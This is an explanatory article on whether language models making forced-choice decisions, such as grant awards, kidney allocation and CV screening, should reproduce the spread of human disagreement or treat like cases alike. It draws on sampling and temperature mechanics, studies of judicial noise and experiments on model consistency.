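# Matching the Spread of Human Decisions and Treating Like Cases Alike

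## What do matching human disagreement and treating like cases alike mean?

Pluralistic alignment is a branch of AI research based on the view that models should represent disagreement among people. Ordinary training of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, tends to average people's judgements into a single preferred answer. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, grant that averaging can be useful when a system must choose an action, but object that it discards information about the range of views people hold and how common each is.

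A much older idea, familiar from law and public administration, is that an authority should treat like cases alike. Both ideas apply when a language model does a forced-choice task, in which the decision-maker must pick one of a fixed set of options, and the people who do the same task disagree about which to pick. Most of what a language model does falls outside this setting.

### A thousand applications that differ only in name and wording

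Suppose a hardship fund receives 1,000 applications for a grant. The applicants' names and wording differ, but the facts that bear on need (income, rent arrears and number of children) are all the same. The rules don't limit the number of grants. Shown any one of these applications, 60% of human assessors would accept it and 40% would reject it. Those shares are the human spread on the case.

The 60% acceptance rate describes a group of assessors, so it doesn't show whether any one of them would make the same decision twice. Six in ten might always accept such a case while the other four never do, or every assessor might accept it on some occasions and reject it on others. Asking each person once can't distinguish these possibilities. Wu and Bodhwani point out that separating disagreement between people from change within one person requires repeated observations of the same person.

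Now give the pile to three model assessors. The first accepts every application, so the fund pays 1,000 grants. The third rejects every application and the fund pays none. The second makes a fresh random draw for each applicant, with a 60% chance of acceptance, and ends up with about 600 grants. (Chance moves the total a little: in 95 batches out of 100 it would fall between roughly 570 and 630.)

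A run is one sampling of a model's answer to a case, and the acceptance rate, p, is the probability that the model accepts the case on a single run. The three assessors have acceptance rates of 1, 0.6 and 0. If a clerk put all 1,000 applications through the second assessor again, it would again accept about 600, but on average 480 applicants would get a different answer from the first time.

### How a language model turns probabilities into one answer

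The second assessor works much as language models ordinarily do. A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with four possible next words after "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

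A decoding method then uses the model's probabilities to choose the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same input always produces the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" appears in 44% of runs. Sampling is more common because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive.

Temperature, written τ, is a number that controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every score by τ before applying softmax, so τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Values below 1 widen the gaps between scores and make the highest-scoring word more likely, while values above 1 make the probabilities more equal. In the textbook's example, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1, and at τ = 100 all four words have a probability of 0.25.

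With only two options the arithmetic is short. Dividing the scores by τ raises the odds of acceptance to the power 1/τ. An acceptance rate of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, so a model that accepts 60% of the time at τ = 1 behaves as follows at other settings:

| Temperature (τ) | Acceptance rate | Expected grants out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 551 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 692 |
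| 0.1 | 0.98 | 983 |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | nearly 1,000 |

The first and second assessors can therefore be the same network run at two temperatures. The third must be a different network, because changing the temperature never changes which option has the higher score.

On some current models, the operator can no longer change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5, like Claude Opus 4.7, returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything other than the default. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes a similar error message, which gives 1 as the only permitted value. But another post there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning effort is "none".

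Reasoning also makes a model's acceptance rate harder to measure. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that this cannot be turned off on that model. The reasoning is sampled, so it can differ between runs of the same case. Suppose it favours the applicant in 60% of runs and goes against them in 40%, and the final answer almost always follows it. The acceptance rate is still 0.6, but the probability of "accept" at the last step is always near 0 or near 1. Measuring the rate therefore requires running the case many times and counting the acceptances.

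Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating three measurements as interchangeable: the probabilities a model gives to the options at the first token, its answers over many samples, and the percentages it reports when asked. The sampled answers are the ones that matter to applicants, and they can differ from the reported percentages. A model could correctly report that 60% of assessors would accept an application and still accept it on every run.

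### Matching the human spread

In *Position*, a roadmap for the field, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) name three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question (it is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable). A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective it is told to adopt, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer to a prompt as often as a stated reference population would.

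Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that, under distributional pluralism, if 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model produces that opinion 70% of the time. A model that does this on a case has a calibrated spread. Of the three grant assessors, only the one that samples at 60% does.

The forced choice makes distributional pluralism the most relevant kind here. An Overton pluralistic assessor would set out the cases for paying and for refusing, which might help a colleague but would leave the box on the form empty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that Overton pluralism needs answers long enough to include several views, and that distributions over short answers may need another concept. A steerable assessor can fill in the box, but only after someone has chosen a perspective for it.

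To say how closely a model matches people, one needs a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. A common choice is total variation distance. Take each option, find the difference between the two probabilities, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

The distance runs from 0, when the two distributions are the same, to 1, when they have no option in common. With two options, the acceptance and rejection rates add up to 1, so both rates differ between the distributions by the same amount. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of these differences, is then the difference between the acceptance rates, as *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) notes. The distance from the human spread is 0.4 for the assessor that always accepts, 0.6 for the one that always rejects, and 0 for the one that samples at 60%.

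A model can be a small distance from human decisions and still never give the minority's answer. For example, if 95% of people would accept a case, a model that always accepts it is only 0.05 away from them. Pooling groups can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps the two groups' probabilities still matches the combined population perfectly, at 0.5, but is off by 0.6 for each group.

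Suppose a fourth assessor accepted the 600 applicants whose surnames come first in the alphabet and rejected the other 400. Its overall acceptance rate would match the human rate of 0.6. But it would not meet Sorensen and colleagues' definition of distributional pluralism, which applies to each prompt separately, because its acceptance rate on each application is either 1 or 0, while the human rate is 0.6.

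The human figure is an estimate. If the fund had asked 100 assessors and 60 had said yes, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so a model that outputs yes in 57% of samples could not fairly be called miscalibrated. The fund would also have to decide whose judgement to copy: its own caseworkers, assessors across the country, or the public. Sorensen and colleagues list the need to choose a target population in advance as one of the idea's limitations.

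### Treating like cases alike

The standard version of "treat like cases alike" in computer science is individual fairness, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). It requires that any two people who are similar with respect to a particular task be treated similarly in that task. Statistical parity, by contrast, is a test for groups. It requires that the people who receive a given decision have the same demographic make-up as the population as a whole. Dwork and colleagues give several examples that satisfy statistical parity but are, in their words, "blatantly unfair" to an individual.

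Applying the phrase "similar with respect to a particular task" requires someone to decide which differences count. Dwork and colleagues envisage a public measure of similarity, perhaps set by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organization, and open to revision. The grant example stipulates that names and wording don't count. A real language model, however, receives them as part of its input, and its acceptance rate might be 0.63 for one letter and 0.56 for another. That would be a difference in treatment even before any random draw. The second assessor is idealized and has a rate of exactly 0.6 for everybody.

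Individual fairness, as Dwork and colleagues define it, limits how much two similar people's chances of an outcome may differ, so it still allows decisions to be made at random. Outcome consistency is stricter because it requires relevantly identical cases to receive the same decision, whatever their chances were beforehand. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) formalizes a similar requirement, under which a classifier is fair on an input only if it gives every similar input the same label.

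Neither requirement determines which decision the fund should make. The same paper notes that fairness, as it defines the term, does not depend on whether the label is correct. An assessor would be perfectly consistent if it turned away all 1,000 applicants or paid them all.

### Where the two demands pull apart

The assessor that samples at 60% meets the first demand exactly, because it accepts each application as often as the human assessors would. It appears to violate the second, because about 600 people get a grant and about 400 do not, and nothing in their circumstances accounts for the difference. Whether it does violate the second demand depends on when one compares the applicants. Judged ex ante, by their chances before the draw, any two applicants are at distance 0, since both had a 60% chance. Judged ex post, by the results after it, an accepted applicant and a rejected one are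 at distance 1, the maximum. The assessors that always accept or always reject treat identical cases alike, but their decisions leave out one side of a real division among people.

| Model assessor | Distance from the human spread | Chance that two applicants get different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts (p = 1) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Samples at 60% (p = 0.6) | 0 | 0.48 |
| Always rejects (p = 0) | 0.6 | 0 |

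The last column is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two separate draws at the same rate p give different results. It is zero only when p is 0 or 1, while the distance from the human spread is zero only when p is 0.6. An assessor that draws afresh for each applicant therefore cannot bring both figures to zero on this pile.

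## Why should a model reproduce human disagreement?

For some uses of a language model, the reason to match the human spread is obvious. A researcher testing a survey question on a model before asking people wants 60% of the simulated answers to be yes if 60% of the real ones will be. A model that always gave the majority's answer would predict a unanimous survey. Most of the uses that Sorensen and colleagues list for distributional pluralism are of this kind: simulating populations, piloting surveys, and studying the internet as a cultural artefact. In these uses, the model's answers don't decide what anyone receives, such as a grant.

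A hardship fund has to pay people or refuse them, not find out what assessors think. If it samples its decisions to match a 60% split among assessors, it will give different decisions to people in the same position. The literature offers two reasons for sampling decisions anyway: it leaves the minority some influence, and it avoids presenting a contested answer as settled.

### Influence for the minority and honesty about disagreement

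*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary training removes a minority view. Developers show annotators pairs of responses, ask which they prefer, and fit a single scoring function, called a reward model, to the answers. They then train the language model to score as highly as it can. If 60% of annotators prefer the first response, it gets the higher score, and training pushes the model towards giving it nearly every time, so the other 40% have almost no effect on what the model does.

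Their alternative is a small set of weighted reward models. For every pair of responses, the reward models that score the first higher should hold a share of the total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. Developers train a separate version of the language model on each reward model, and the system can then pick a version at random for each request, with probabilities set by the weights. On the grant applications, the view of the 40% who would refuse would determine about 400 of the 1,000 decisions. Halpern and colleagues call random picking especially valuable in creative work, such as writing stories and generating images, where variety is useful in itself, so applying it to grants is a further step.

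In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) study models that choose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. They argue that when there is no objectively correct answer, an aligned model should represent the range of plausible moral judgements, including disagreement. A model that returns one option every time hides that disagreement, and people may find it harder to contest a recommendation that looks authoritative.

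The worry is reasonable, but sampling does little for the person who gets the decision. A rejected applicant receives one letter with one answer, and can't tell from it that the model would have accepted on six runs out of ten. An auditor who had all the letters could see the split. The fund would inform applicants better by telling each of them that 60% of assessors would accept the application, and it could do that while accepting everyone or rejecting everyone. Honesty about disagreement is therefore a reason to publish the spread, but deciding by it has to be justified by the argument about influence, or by the separate argument that varied decision-makers are less likely to reject the same person everywhere.

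### Sampling agrees with people less often

Suppose 60% of the fund's human assessors would accept an application, and the fund compares the model's answer with that of an assessor picked at random. If the model accepts at random with probability 0.6, both accept with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both reject with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. A model that always accepts agrees whenever the assessor accepts, which is 60% of the time.

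No other acceptance rate does better. A model that accepts at rate q agrees with the person with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, and that is highest when q is 1. The same holds for any uneven split:

| People who accept | Agreement if the model samples at that rate | Agreement if it always gives the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
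| 90% | 82% | 90% |

Suppose 60% of assessors would accept a case, and a model has to predict what one of them would decide. If the model must give a single answer, it should always give the majority's. If it can give a percentage, it should give 60%. One common way to score such forecasts is to count an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, and square the difference between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 60% then has an average penalty of 0.24, against 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. Good prediction therefore requires estimating how assessors' decisions are split, but it gives the model no reason to pick its answers at random in the same proportions.

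Representation is a different aim, because it depends on who agrees with the decisions as well as on how many do. Assume for now that each assessor holds a firm view about these applications. The model that always accepts always agrees with six assessors in ten and never agrees with the other four. A model that samples at 60% agrees with the accepting assessors on 60% of applications and with the refusing ones on 40%. The minority gains 40 percentage points and the larger majority loses 40, so average agreement falls from 60% to 52%. Someone who cares how agreement is distributed might accept that loss. But distributing it equally would mean sampling at 50%, so that each group agrees with half the decisions. Matching the spread exactly requires a belief that a group's influence should be proportional to its size, which is itself a political principle.

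The argument also depends on the same people being outvoted repeatedly. Suppose the fund handles many kinds of case, assessors split 60/40 on each, and a different 40% is in the minority each time. Over a year, every assessor would agree with an always-majority model on about 60% of cases and with a sampling model on about 52%. Sampling would represent everyone less well, including people who had just been outvoted. Sampling helps only people who are repeatedly in the minority, and whether such people exist depends on why assessors disagree.

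### Values, severity and wavering

Sorensen and colleagues object that standard training treats human variation "as noise instead of signal". *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book on variability in professional judgement, treats the same kind of disagreement as a defect. It defines noise as unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be identical, and says organizations should reduce it.

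They divide it into parts. Level noise is the difference between people who are generally strict and people who are generally lenient. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases: one assessor gives more weight to children, another to rent arrears. Some pattern noise lasts, while some comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure, and the authors call this passing part occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer treatment, gives the formula:

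system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The terms are squared because each is a standard deviation, and the squares of standard deviations add when the sources of variation are independent.

An organization can measure noise with a noise audit, in which many people judge the same cases separately. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues reported an early one in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981). In late 1979 interviewers gave American federal judges sixteen short descriptions of bank robberies and frauds and asked what sentence each offender should serve. The average prison term was seven years. For the same crime, two randomly chosen judges differed on average by more than three and a half years, according to Kahneman's essay *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021).

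Clancy and colleagues split the variance in the answers of 208 judges by source:

| Source of variation | Whether to imprison | Length of prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 37% | 45% |
| The judge's overall tendency | 10% | 21% |
| Interactions among the facts and between judge and facts | 53% | 34% |

The decision whether to imprison is a forced choice, like the grant decision. Judges' general harshness or leniency accounts for only a tenth of the variation in it, and much more comes from interactions between judge and case. For prison terms, the researchers could trace 22.8 of the 34 percentage points to differences in how judges weighed individual facts. The type of offence mattered most, since judges disagreed about how much worse a bank robbery is than a fraud.

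Some of this disagreement looks like a difference in values. One card described a first offender aged 18 to 24 who had followed others into an armed bank robbery in which a victim was badly hurt. When asked the main purpose of the sentence, 39% of the judges who answered said deterring other people, 25% said rehabilitation, 18% said deterring this offender, 10% said retribution and 8% said keeping him off the streets. Clancy and colleagues conclude that the disparities come from systematic differences in outlook, not from judges improvising their sentences.

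But each judge sentenced each offender only once. If some judges would have chosen a different sentence a week later, the analysis would have counted that inconsistency among the interactions, where it can't be distinguished from lasting disagreement.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked the same people the same questions. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the details shuffled. Nearly everyone agreed on three of these six pairs, and individuals gave their usual answer to those three more than 99% of the time.

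The other three pairs divided people. In one, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants, while patient B would gain 20 years and had one, but had waited longer and would be able to work more. Participants chose A 63% of the time. The average participant gave their own more frequent answer 85.8% of the time.

The averages and standard deviations that Boerstler and colleagues report let us compare disagreement between people with disagreement within one person. Two people drawn at random give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), as do two runs of a model. One person asked on two occasions gives different answers with probability 2s(1 − s), where s is that person's stability. The average of this probability over all participants is 2[m(1 − m) − d²], where m is the mean stability and d is its standard deviation.

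| Split between the patients | Mean stability | Two people give different answers | One person gives different answers on two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63/37 | 85.8% | 47% | 20% |
| 53/47 | 86.4% | 50% | 19% |
| 72/28 | 87.9% | 40% | 17% |

On each pair, the figure for one person is roughly two-fifths of the figure for two people. So about 40% of the spread came from individuals wavering, and the rest came from differences between people that lasted at least a fortnight. Severity plays no part, because somebody always gets the kidney. The estimate is rough and comes from a few dozen online participants judging imaginary patients, but it is enough to rule out reading a 63/37 split as 63 people with one conviction and 37 with another.

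Participants mostly wavered on choices that were close calls for them, and haste doesn't seem to be the cause. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two patients' scores, the more often the person switched answers. On the evenly split pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it.

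In a follow-up study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 participants completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the question. Many relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and Keswani and colleagues point out that you can't tell which from a record of choices alone.

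### Which differences are worth copying

The influence argument applies when people disagree because of lasting differences in values. Someone who thinks debt matters more than family size will disagree with the majority on many applications, and can explain why. If that view never affects a decision, the majority overrules the same identifiable group whenever they disagree.

Severity is harder to judge, because whether it is a mistake depends on what the rules leave open. If the fund's policy is to pay anyone more than two months behind on rent, an assessor who refuses such people is misapplying the policy, and there is no reason for a model to imitate the mistake. If the policy requires only "serious hardship", a strict assessor may hold a defensible view of what counts as serious.

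It is hard to find a reason for a model to copy wavering. Nobody believes that the same application deserves a grant on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should learn from changes in a person's decisions that follow from reflection, but not from those caused by fatigue or lapses of attention. Wavering does indicate that a case is close, but the fund could respond to that by asking for more evidence or a second opinion.

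Replacing each assessor's varying decisions with their usual answer can greatly change the acceptance rate a model is meant to match. If six assessors in ten always accept and four always refuse, the rate stays at 60%. If all ten accept on 60% of occasions, the rate rises from 60% to 100%, because accepting is everyone's usual answer.

Halpern and colleagues' method can't distinguish these two situations. It assumes that each annotator has fixed preferences, and it uses only the share who chose each response, not their identities. As they acknowledge, infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same shares. A model calibrated to such data will reproduce wavering along with conviction. Separating the two requires questioning the same people repeatedly, which is slow and expensive. Of the 1,227 participants who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, only 132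 completed all five sessions.

### Whose disagreement to copy

Even a perfect measurement of human disagreement describes only the group measured. Suppose 60% of the fund's caseworkers would accept the standard application, along with 45% of the public and 80% of people who have themselves received a grant. A model would pay about 600 of the 1,000 applicants if calibrated to the caseworkers, 450 if calibrated to the public and 800 if calibrated to past recipients. Statistics can't determine which group the model should match. Each has some claim to be the reference population, because caseworkers know the rules, the public may be paying for the grants, and past recipients know what hardship is like.

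The gaps between real groups can be large. Sorensen and colleagues used Japan and the United States as targets for a set of opinion questions, and the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two countries was 0.26. This distance is another measure of the gap between distributions, and it is 0 when they are identical. No single set of answer rates could match both countries. The kidney studies raise a similar problem, because their participants were lay people, and Keswani and colleagues note that medical professionals might decide differently.

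Once it has named the group, the fund must also decide whether to count people or decisions. If six of ten caseworkers would accept the standard application, and the four who would refuse it handle two-thirds of the files, then 60% of caseworkers favour acceptance but only a third of applicants receive it. Managers can't reliably estimate the amount of disagreement from memory either. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much expert judgements vary, the median guess was 10%. *How noisy is your company*, an article in strategy+business, puts the real variation at up to four or five times that.

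Any reference population will hold some bad views. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a distributionally pluralistic model gives harmful answers as often as people do. If 95% of caseworkers would pay an applicant and 5% would refuse because the name sounds foreign, a model that matched this split would refuse about 50 of every 1,000 such applicants, reproducing the caseworkers' prejudice. They suggest limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers, so somebody has to decide what is reasonable before any matching begins.

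Halpern and colleagues offer a more mechanical filter. They prove that a designer can remove reward models that disagree with the population far more often than the best available one does, with a limited loss of calibration. In the example, a reward model that favors refusing disagrees with 95% of caseworkers, and one that favors accepting disagrees with 5%, so the filter could remove the prejudiced view. But it could do so only because the view is rare. If 40% of caseworkers shared the prejudice, the figures would be 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5. The theorem covers only ratios above 2, so the filter would not remove the view.

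Sorensen and colleagues also say that randomness is undesirable where an operator needs tight control over a model's behaviour, as in customer support. Grant assessment is more like customer support than a survey. The fund's staff have to explain refusals, and if the model drew its answers at random, they can't use the facts of the case to explain why it refused one applicant and paid the next.

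## Do today's models match human disagreement or repeat their own decisions?

Current models do neither reliably. On moral choices that divide people, they tend to give the same answer almost every time. On the same job applications, they change enough answers between runs to alter who makes a shortlist. Researchers have mostly measured these failures separately. Studies of moral judgement compare a model's answers with people's, while audits of hiring tools compare a model's answers across runs.

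### One answer nearly every time

In their kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues asked nine models to choose between two patients in 14 cases. The patients could differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. They differed in only one of these in nine cases, and in at least two in the other five. Each model answered the whole set 60 times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers compared its answers with the answers people had given to the same cases in an earlier experiment.

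People departed from the majority's choice in 17.3% of their answers. Among the eight models with reported figures, this rate ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 3.6% and GPT-4o at 3.0%. All these models date from 2024 or 2025.

The majority in question is each model's own. The paper's appendix lists how often each model picked each patient, and for most models the share of picks that differ from the model's usual choice matches the published figure. GPT-4o is an exception, since its picks give about 0.1%. The figures therefore measure how often a model departs from its own usual choice, and a model that always chose the patient most people would turn down would still score 0%.

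Raising the temperature did little to widen the spread of GPT-4o's answers. Dickerson and colleagues reran the choices ten times at a temperature of 2. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced gibberish at that setting, while GPT-4o still gave the same answer in all ten runs on 12 of the 14 choices. This may be because doubling the temperature in the softmax formula only reduces the odds to their square root. If a model favours one patient by 10,000 to 1, the odds fall to 100 to 1, and the other patient still gets the kidney in only one run out of 101.

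The models were much less consistent when the researchers changed details that shouldn't matter. Describing patient B before patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient on 36% of the choices, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's on 21%. Asking the 14 questions in a different order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference on 43% of them. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same preferences throughout. So a model can give the same answer on nearly every run and still treat like cases differently, because its answer depends on which patient the prompt describes first.

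A model can also repeat an answer that most people did not choose. On pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' study, the models agreed with people where people were nearly unanimous. But on several of the pairs that divided people, most models chose the patient that the majority of people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and to working hours after the transplant, and less to time spent waiting.

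### The gap widens as people disagree

Kidney choices are few and artificial. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger set of 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe something they did and others judge whether it was acceptable. Each dilemma has about 32 human judgements on average, and the researchers asked each model for the same number. They tested ten models from six families (GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen), including GPT-4o mini, o1 and o3-mini.

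The share of people who called the behaviour acceptable differed from the share of model answers that did by an average of 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. With two possible answers, this difference is the total variation distance. Drawing answers from a panel of different models reduced it to 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a particular age and gender gave results no better than those of the plain GPT models.

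The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed, but it rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel where people divided almost evenly. Any model that mostly gives one answer would show some of this increase, because a fixed answer is close to a 95/5 split and far from a 50/50 one.

On an evenly split dilemma, a model that always gave the same answer would be off by 0.5. The GPT models' gap of 0.34 is smaller, so they must have given both answers on some of these dilemmas. A model that matched people perfectly would still show a gap of about 0.1, because 32 human answers and 32 model answers are small samples. The GPT models fall between the two, somewhat nearer to the model that never varies.

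The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4o mini rewrote the posts to disguise where they came from, and the models judged these paraphrases instead of the originals that people had judged. Forum users can also read one another's comments before replying, which makes their judgements less independent than survey answers. Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by prompting models with sampled sets of human values, but it remained wide for ordinary models on the dilemmas where someone might want advice.

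### When models choose a lottery

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether a model gives one answer every time only because the question gives it no way to express doubt. They added a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it across the whole range of pairs, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still far less than people. They then replaced the coin with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", and the models seldom chose those either.

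Three of the same researchers later got the opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran seven of the models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations, and gave each configuration ten sessions on each version of the case. The two patients were identical except that patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or taken drugs, and had since stopped. The models could choose patient A, patient B or "decide randomly".

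Of the people who answered this question, 67.6% chose patient A and 3.2% chose patient B, leaving about 29% who wanted a random decision. The models chose the random decision in 82.6% of trials.

Hosseini and colleagues think their results differ from the earlier study's because the cases differ. They argue that models use age and dependants because these are widely accepted reasons to prefer one patient. In their own cases, the patients differed only in past behaviour, and the models rated the unfairness of deciding on that basis at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for people. The wording of the third option mattered less. In a follow-up, five of the models chose it in 79% of answers when it read "decide randomly" and 74% when it read "flip a coin".

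A model that replies "decide randomly" on every run is repeating a single decision, one that only about three in ten people would make, rather than sampling an answer. Suppose a hospital followed the choice of one person picked at random, and tossed a fair coin if that person wanted a random decision. Patient A would get the kidney about 82% of the time (67.6% plus half of 29.2%). If the hospital followed the model instead, patient A would get it half the time.

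The exceptions among the 19 configurations didn't match people either. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose patient A and never chose to decide at random. GPT-5.4 mini spread its answers and came closest to the human shares, but it gave the kidney to patient B in roughly 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people.

These models didn't always repeat their decisions. On questions that asked for a rating, the typical model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of sessions, depending on the question. Context also affected the main result, as the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation.

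### Training a model towards the human split

If models don't match people by default, further training might make them. The usual method shows the model a question along with the share of people who chose each answer, and penalizes it with a formula called cross-entropy. Suppose 60% of people say yes and the model says yes with probability q. The penalty is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. A model that always said yes would receive an infinite penalty, because it would give zero probability to an answer that 40% of people chose.

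In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) applied this method to OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Jo trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 70% of the questions and tested it on a separate 15%.

Jo measured the results by Wasserstein distance, which takes account of the order of the answers. It is the smallest total movement of probability that turns the model's distribution into the human one, with each amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. If a model answers "a top priority", the distance is smaller when people say "important, but not a top priority" than when they say "should not be done".

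| Version of the model | Mean Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| Best single temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| After training, on unseen questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question separately | 0.11 |

Choosing a separate temperature for each question requires knowing how people answered it, so the last row is a benchmark and not a usable method. The 0.17 is more interesting because a single temperature setting achieved roughly half the improvement that training did, even though temperature can't change which answer the model favours.

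Training can therefore bring a model closer to the human spread, including on new questions of the same kind. But Jo tested one very small model and read the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, so the result may not carry over to models that reason before they answer. Jo also trained the model on answers from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess what 100 people said, and reports that the model lost its creative abilities as a side effect.

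Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on individual kidney decisions. They trained on the first 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested on the last ten. Training raised the share of decisions that the best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted correctly from 58.0% to 76.7%. With the coin flip as a third option, the share rose from 45.2% to 65.8%. A decision tree, a far simpler program fitted to the same data, predicted 77.6% without the coin flip and 64.4% with it.

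Higher accuracy doesn't show that the spread has improved, because accuracy is highest when a model always gives the most likely answer. The coin flips are more informative. None of the four models chose the coin before training, and afterwards they chose it often. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where people did. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that training made the models more indecisive without teaching them when indecision is appropriate.

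That conclusion may be too harsh, because each test compares one answer from a model with one answer from one person. Suppose people chose the coin at random in 30% of cases. If a model did the same, only 30% of its coin flips would match a person's, and the other 70% would look misplaced even though its rate was right on every case. The result shows that the models can't predict which individual will choose the coin on which pair. Researchers would need many people's answers to each pair to find out whether the models choose the coin at the right rate.

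### The same CV seven times

Hiring audits test something simpler, whether a model gives the same answer when it rereads the same application. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) ran 572 real CVs through each of four systems seven times. The CVs covered 11 occupations, and the researchers paired each CV with one job description for its occupation. Every system rated the CV on seven criteria, such as skills and experience. A fixed formula converted these ratings into a score from 0 to 100, and CVs were labelled "fit" or "not fit" according to a threshold score.

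Two of the systems were language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The other two, JEV and Laya, were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text.

| System | Labels that differ from the CV's usual label | Top-five candidates missing from an average run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
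| Laya | 0% | 0% |

For GPT-6 Luna, the first column implies that two of the seven runs would give different labels to between 7% and 11% of the CVs, depending on whether the changes are spread across many applicants or concentrated on a few. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the range is about 2% to 3%.

Shortlists are much less stable than labels. Ul Haq and colleagues averaged each CV's seven scores, took the five CVs with the highest averages in each occupation as the reference shortlist, and counted how many of those five each run left out. On average, GPT-6 Luna left out about one and a half of the five, and GPT-6.1 Sol left out nearly one. A change of a few points rarely moves a CV across the threshold but can easily drop it below a close rival. Ties account for part of the instability, because the language models' coarser scores leave more candidates tied at the cut-off.

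An employer can't remove this variation by lowering the temperature, because both language models accept only the default setting when they reason. The variation also makes discrimination harder to detect. Adding a name or a demographic detail to a CV pushed between 24.5% and 50% of GPT-6 Luna's top-five candidates off the shortlist, but just running the model again changes the shortlist by 29.6%.

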